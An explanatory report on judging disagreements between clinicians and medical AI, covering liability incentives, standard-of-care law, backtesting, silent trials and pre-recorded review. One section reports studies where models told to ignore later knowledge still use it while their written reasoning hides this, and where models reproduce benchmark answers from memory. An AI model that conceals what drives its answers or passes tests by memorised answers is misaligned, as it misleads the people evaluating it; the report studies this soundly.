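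If jurors punish doctors for rejecting correct AI advice, doctors have a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong. This would be a form of *defensive medicine*, choosing care to avoid lawsuits rather than to benefit the patient. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says radiologists may avoid disagreeing with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face the worry and discomfort of unnecessary tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

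A doctor's interests can differ from the patient's, as in the case of the flagged brain scan. Suppose the chance of a bleed is 1.1% after the radiologist has cleared the scan, and a missed bleed is 20 times as bad for the patient as a false alarm. The expected loss is 0.011 × 20 = 0.22 from overruling the flag and 0.989 from following it, so overruling is much better for the patient. A radiologist who also fears being sued may count a missed bleed as 100 times as bad, since false alarms rarely lead to lawsuits. The expected loss from overruling then rises to 1.1, which makes following the flag safer for the radiologist.

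Treatment decisions seem to create a similar incentive. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). The patient was harmed in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

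The physician in the new study gave a patient with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI recommended | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
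| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Americans rated the physician's choice of dose 0.42 points higher when the AI supported it, whether or not the dose was standard. They rated the standard dose only 0.29 points higher than the nonstandard one. The German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but there were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals.

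Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians have a strong incentive to accept AI advice that matches standard care. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings in all three groups, which would leave physicians free to use their own judgment. "Similar" is loose, because the study's equivalence test allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. The study also used only one invented case, and differences of less than a point on a rating scale don't show how many verdicts would change.

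These experiments measure the opinions of jurors and experts, not how doctors act. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 said they trusted it when it agreed. But a radiologist who doesn't trust the AI's flag might still follow it for fear of a lawsuit, which these figures don't measure.

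### Whether the standard of care includes AI advice

A doctor's legal position depends partly on whether competent practice now includes following the AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* finds that English law currently imposes no general duty to follow it. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question, or may do worse for patients like the one being treated.

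The article argues that a duty could arise if regulators had approved the system, a body such as NICE had endorsed it for that use, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. A doctor who then rejected the advice would have to give a reason based on the patient or a known limitation of the system, not general unease about AI. Under current law, following the AI isn't a complete defense, because blindly relying on advice that contradicts the clinical signs can be negligent.

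The requirement for an understandable explanation is open to question. If a system had a long record of being right when it disagreed with doctors about similar patients, that record would be a good reason to follow it even without an explanation. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, without knowing exactly how. The requirement is easier to defend when the record is short or comes from patients unlike the current one, because an explanation may then be the only way to notice that the AI is wrong.

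American law may be growing more open to such arguments. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence courts but don't bind them, approved a new statement on medical malpractice. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that customary practice informs the new standard but doesn't determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) points out that juries can sometimes find that a customary practice falls short of competent care. A jury in a state that adopted this approach could find a doctor negligent for ignoring a reliable AI even if most doctors ignored it too.

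For now, American rules mostly concern who is responsible for the decision. Shryock (2026) reports in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* that state laws and medical boards increasingly hold clinicians accountable for accepting or rejecting AI recommendations. Law professor Sara Gerke told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so the mock-jury results are an early indication of how such cases might go.

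## Recording both judgments before the outcome

To avoid the hindsight that affects jurors, a hospital could test its AI system on old cases, giving it only the facts on file when the doctor decided. Researchers call this a *backtest*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a backtest gives results immediately, while a test on future events can take months or years.

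A replay can mislead because the outcome may be in the language model's training data. A general-purpose model's training data probably doesn't include a private hospital file, but it may include a published case report. Published test cases carry a particular risk. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some models could reproduce whole test questions and their reference answers when neither was in the input.

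Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. Researchers running a backtest in 2026 can ask whether a patient will relapse before 2030 only if the patient has already relapsed, because otherwise nobody knows the answer yet. A model could get such questions right by always answering yes.

An AI system's stored memory can also leak later information into a test. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) tested a search system that reused records of earlier searches. Reusing them made its results worse in all 12 tests. When a replay of past searches also let the system use records from later ones, the measured harm was 32.7% to 48.4% smaller. A hospital relying on that replay would have underestimated the harm.

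### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

One possible fix is to tell the model to use only what people knew on a certain date. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models from 2024. In one task, the model had to suppose it was a past date and predict a company's share price a year after that date. *ExAnte* first checked that the model could recall the real price when asked directly. It then counted a prediction as a leak if it missed the real price by less than 3% of the share price on the supposed date.

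Another task was to give the exact dates of about 300 events that nobody could have predicted, such as the grounding of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* in 2012. The supposed current date was a week, a month or a year before each event, so a correct answer counted as a leak. The table shows leaks before and after the researchers added an instruction to ignore later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
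|---|---|---|---|
| Share price a year later | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Event a week later | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Event a year later | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o stopped repeating the real share price, but its forecasts weren't sensible. Their average distance from human analysts' predictions rose from $72 to $491. In a third task, listing research papers published before a given date, no prompt brought any model's leakage below 38%.

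In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine mostly newer models on 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some of the questions resolved before any model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after every model's cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap between their Brier scores on the two sets.

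The later questions were not much harder for human forecasters, who scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

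Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to catch the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained to reason contained no reference to later events. Yet those models had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067).

### Changing the date on the case

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, detects hindsight by changing the date and keeping the data the same. The test uses American economic figures for 258 months, as they stood when first published. For each month, a model proposes eight hypotheses about the market, each predicting a direction. It does this for four versions of the case:

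1. The true date, with background details that help to identify the period.
2. The true date without those details.
3. No date and no identifying details.
4. A false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then compares the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, with the share in 36 calm months. In an invented example, a model given the date is pessimistic 60% of the time in crisis months and 30% in calm ones, a gap of 30 points. Without the date, the gap is only 10 points, so the other 20 come from the date rather than the economic figures.

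The date had a clear effect on all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Pessimism also followed the false dates. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted its answers by the false dates than by the true ones.

The test also estimates when each model's usable knowledge ends. The estimates for 12 models spanned 22 months, and some fell up to eight months before the developer's stated date. An old case can therefore be a fair test for one model but not another.

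A hospital could borrow the method by submitting an old case with its true date, a false date and no date. If the advice changes when nothing medical depends on the date, the replay is unreliable. Unchanged advice would be weaker evidence that the replay is reliable, because removing the date doesn't remove what the model knows, and the model may recognize the case from other details. Jia's main results come from a single economic task, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in medicine.

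### Silent trials

It is safer to record both judgments before the outcome exists, so that it can't leak into either one. In a *silent trial*, an AI system runs on live cases and the hospital stores its advice without showing it to the clinicians. *STEP* (2026) requires the system to be frozen, so that every case tests the same version. It cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, that review also found that researchers use inconsistent terms and have no formal guidance for these trials.

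McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, point to a lack of evidence about how AI performs in the places that use it. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants that had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets.

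*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of HemaGuide, an AI system that recommends treatment for blood cancers. At Heidelberg University Hospital, HemaGuide processed each patient's file the day before a tumor board of specialists decided on treatment. The board did not see HemaGuide's advice.

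Of 92 consecutive cases over a month, 64 met the criteria for inclusion. Two hematologists compared HemaGuide's advice with the board's decision, giving up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment and four for adapting doses and risks to the patient. A score of eight or more out of ten counted as agreement, and a third reviewer settled differences between the hematologists. The reviewers found 53 agreements and 11 disagreements.

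The board's decision served as the reference label, so the 82.8% agreement rate is not an accuracy rate. In four of the 11 disagreements, both treatments were consistent with guidelines. Zoller and colleagues recommend that independent outside experts adjudicate in future trials.

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) used a separate judge. At a hospital in Riyadh, emergency physicians rated the urgency of about 138 patients on a five-level scale. A research assistant then gave the patients' details to ChatGPT (GPT-4). When the ratings differed, a senior consultant assessed the patient without seeing either rating, and so could disagree with both.

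In the published tables, the consultant agreed with the physician in 13 of 21 cases and with ChatGPT in nine. That adds up to 22, which is impossible if the physician and ChatGPT disagreed in all 21, and another table shows only 20 disagreements. Even with correct totals, the sample would be too small to show that the physicians were better, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the study's design is more useful than its result.

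### What silence leaves out

A silent trial cannot show how experts would have responded to the AI's advice, because they never see it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's recommendation. Their initial diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the recommendation in 395 of those. Their final diagnosis was correct in 379 of these 395 assessments, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected the recommendation.

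Tumor boards may change their minds less often. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* cites one study in which boards that saw the AI's recommendation changed their own in about half of the disagreements. Experts may also choose something that neither they nor the AI first proposed. Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more tests if an AI contradicted them, and many others said they would seek a second opinion.

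Advice can also change how clinicians handle later patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an AI system checked visits by two groups of clinicians but showed its alerts to only one. The clinicians who saw alerts gradually learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. By running the AI silently for one group and openly for another, researchers can therefore measure effects that a fully silent trial misses.

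Neither design shows what would have happened if the other option had been chosen, so the problem of selective labels remains even when both judgments are recorded in advance.

### What to fix in advance

Guidelines for AI trials cover part of what a record needs. SPIRIT-AI applies to trial protocols and CONSORT-AI to published reports. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* summarizes them as guidance that researchers should specify the AI system, its inputs, how people will interact with it, and how errors and updates will be handled. A record used to judge a disagreement must also cover the human's side, the losses and the review.

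Without a list of the facts each party had, a reviewer cannot tell whether a recommendation was right given those facts. For the AI, the list should include the exact version and instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which an AI system checked suspected errors in medical notes. Changing only its instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

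The two judgments can be scored properly against a later outcome only if both parties gave probabilities, and they should use the same scale. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists in predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. The specialists used four risk categories, while the model gave finer-grained probabilities. The planned analysis supported the conclusion that the model was not meaningfully worse than the specialists in any of three phases. When the researchers reduced the model's answers to the same four categories, that conclusion no longer held in the first phase.

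The model in that study also gave false reassurance less often than the specialists, but it did so by rating more patients as high-risk. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed complication is compared with a false alarm. A hospital should assign a numerical loss to each of these errors before it sees either recommendation, so that nobody can choose the numbers to favour one side.

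Reviewers should see only what was available at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior physicians rated patients' urgency from the triage conversation, vital signs and demographic details. They did not see the nurse's rating, the AI's output, test results or the final diagnosis. They disagreed on 155 of 657 cases, which they settled by discussion and majority vote. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to resolve such disagreements and keeping the original ratings.

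The hospital must also choose between implicit criteria, where reviewers rely on their own judgment of good care, and explicit criteria, which are written rules. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* used a largely implicit review. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits, each with a list of diagnoses and orders, without knowing whether the list came from an AI or the treating clinician. They marked every item they disagreed with and anything missing. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider the AI and the treating clinicians equivalent if they differed by less than one mark per visit.

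*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) labeled each of its explicit rules as coming from a guideline, established medical knowledge or the researchers' own choice, so critics can see which rules to challenge. Two clinicians who reviewed the same cases still agreed on only 80% of verdicts. Agreement can be much lower even when everyone applies the same guidelines. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe three urologists who showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

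Explicit rules can also omit something important. An AI-written note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns will pass a checklist with no item on follow-up. These studies reviewed different kinds of decisions, so they do not show which type of criteria produces more agreement. A reasonable compromise is to use written rules but let reviewers depart from them if they record why.

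A hospital can decide in advance that outcomes will count towards each party's long-term record but will not by themselves change the verdict on a single decision, because a good result can follow bad decisions. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined AI systems working through hospital cases step by step. In a sample of runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, GPT-6.1 Sol found an unacceptable earlier decision in 60.0%, and a second AI judge found one in 66.7%.

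### A record for the clinic patient

Here is how the record might look for the patient in the clinic example, if the clinic were running a silent trial.

| Item | Entry made before the outcome |
|---|---|
| AI's information | Symptoms and medical record; no examination |
| Doctor's information | The same, plus a reassuring sign found on examination |
| AI's judgment | 10% risk; refer |
| Doctor's judgment, made without seeing the AI's | 3% risk; send home |
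| Losses, set for all such patients | Missed case 20, needless referral 1 |
| Reviewers | Three doctors who see all the facts above, but not the two judgments or the outcome |
| Method | Each reviewer estimates the risk alone; the middle estimate decides |
| Use of the outcome | Check after six months; add to both parties' Brier scores |

The clinic follows the doctor and sends the patient home. The reviewers then put the risk at 4%, 6% and 9%, so the clinic uses 6%. The reviewers find the sign reassuring, but less so than the doctor did. The next table shows the verdict under the recorded losses, and what it would be if the clinic had considered a missed case only ten times as bad as a needless referral.

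| Loss from a missed case | Expected loss of referring | Expected loss of sending home | Better recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.94 | 1.20 | The AI's |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.60 | The doctor's |

The verdict changes when a missed case is about 15.7 times as bad as a needless referral (0.94/0.06). With either set of losses, each party made the right choice given its own estimate.

If the clinic had not written the losses down, the outcome could easily have influenced a reviewer's choice of figures. A reviewer who learned that the patient was ill might feel that 20 was obviously correct, while one who learned that the patient was well might settle on 10. Because the losses were recorded, the verdict in favour of the AI stands whether or not the patient is ill. If the patient is ill, the AI's Brier score is 0.81 and the doctor's is 0.94. If the patient is well, the scores are 0.01 and 0.001,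 slightly favouring the doctor.

The clinic should reopen a verdict only if the record left out information that was available at the visit. If the six-month check turns up a blood result that was in the patient's file that morning but missing from the record, the reviewers should estimate the risk again with that result included, because the doctor or the AI could have used it. A scan from the following month would not justify reopening the verdict, since nobody could have seen it at the visit.
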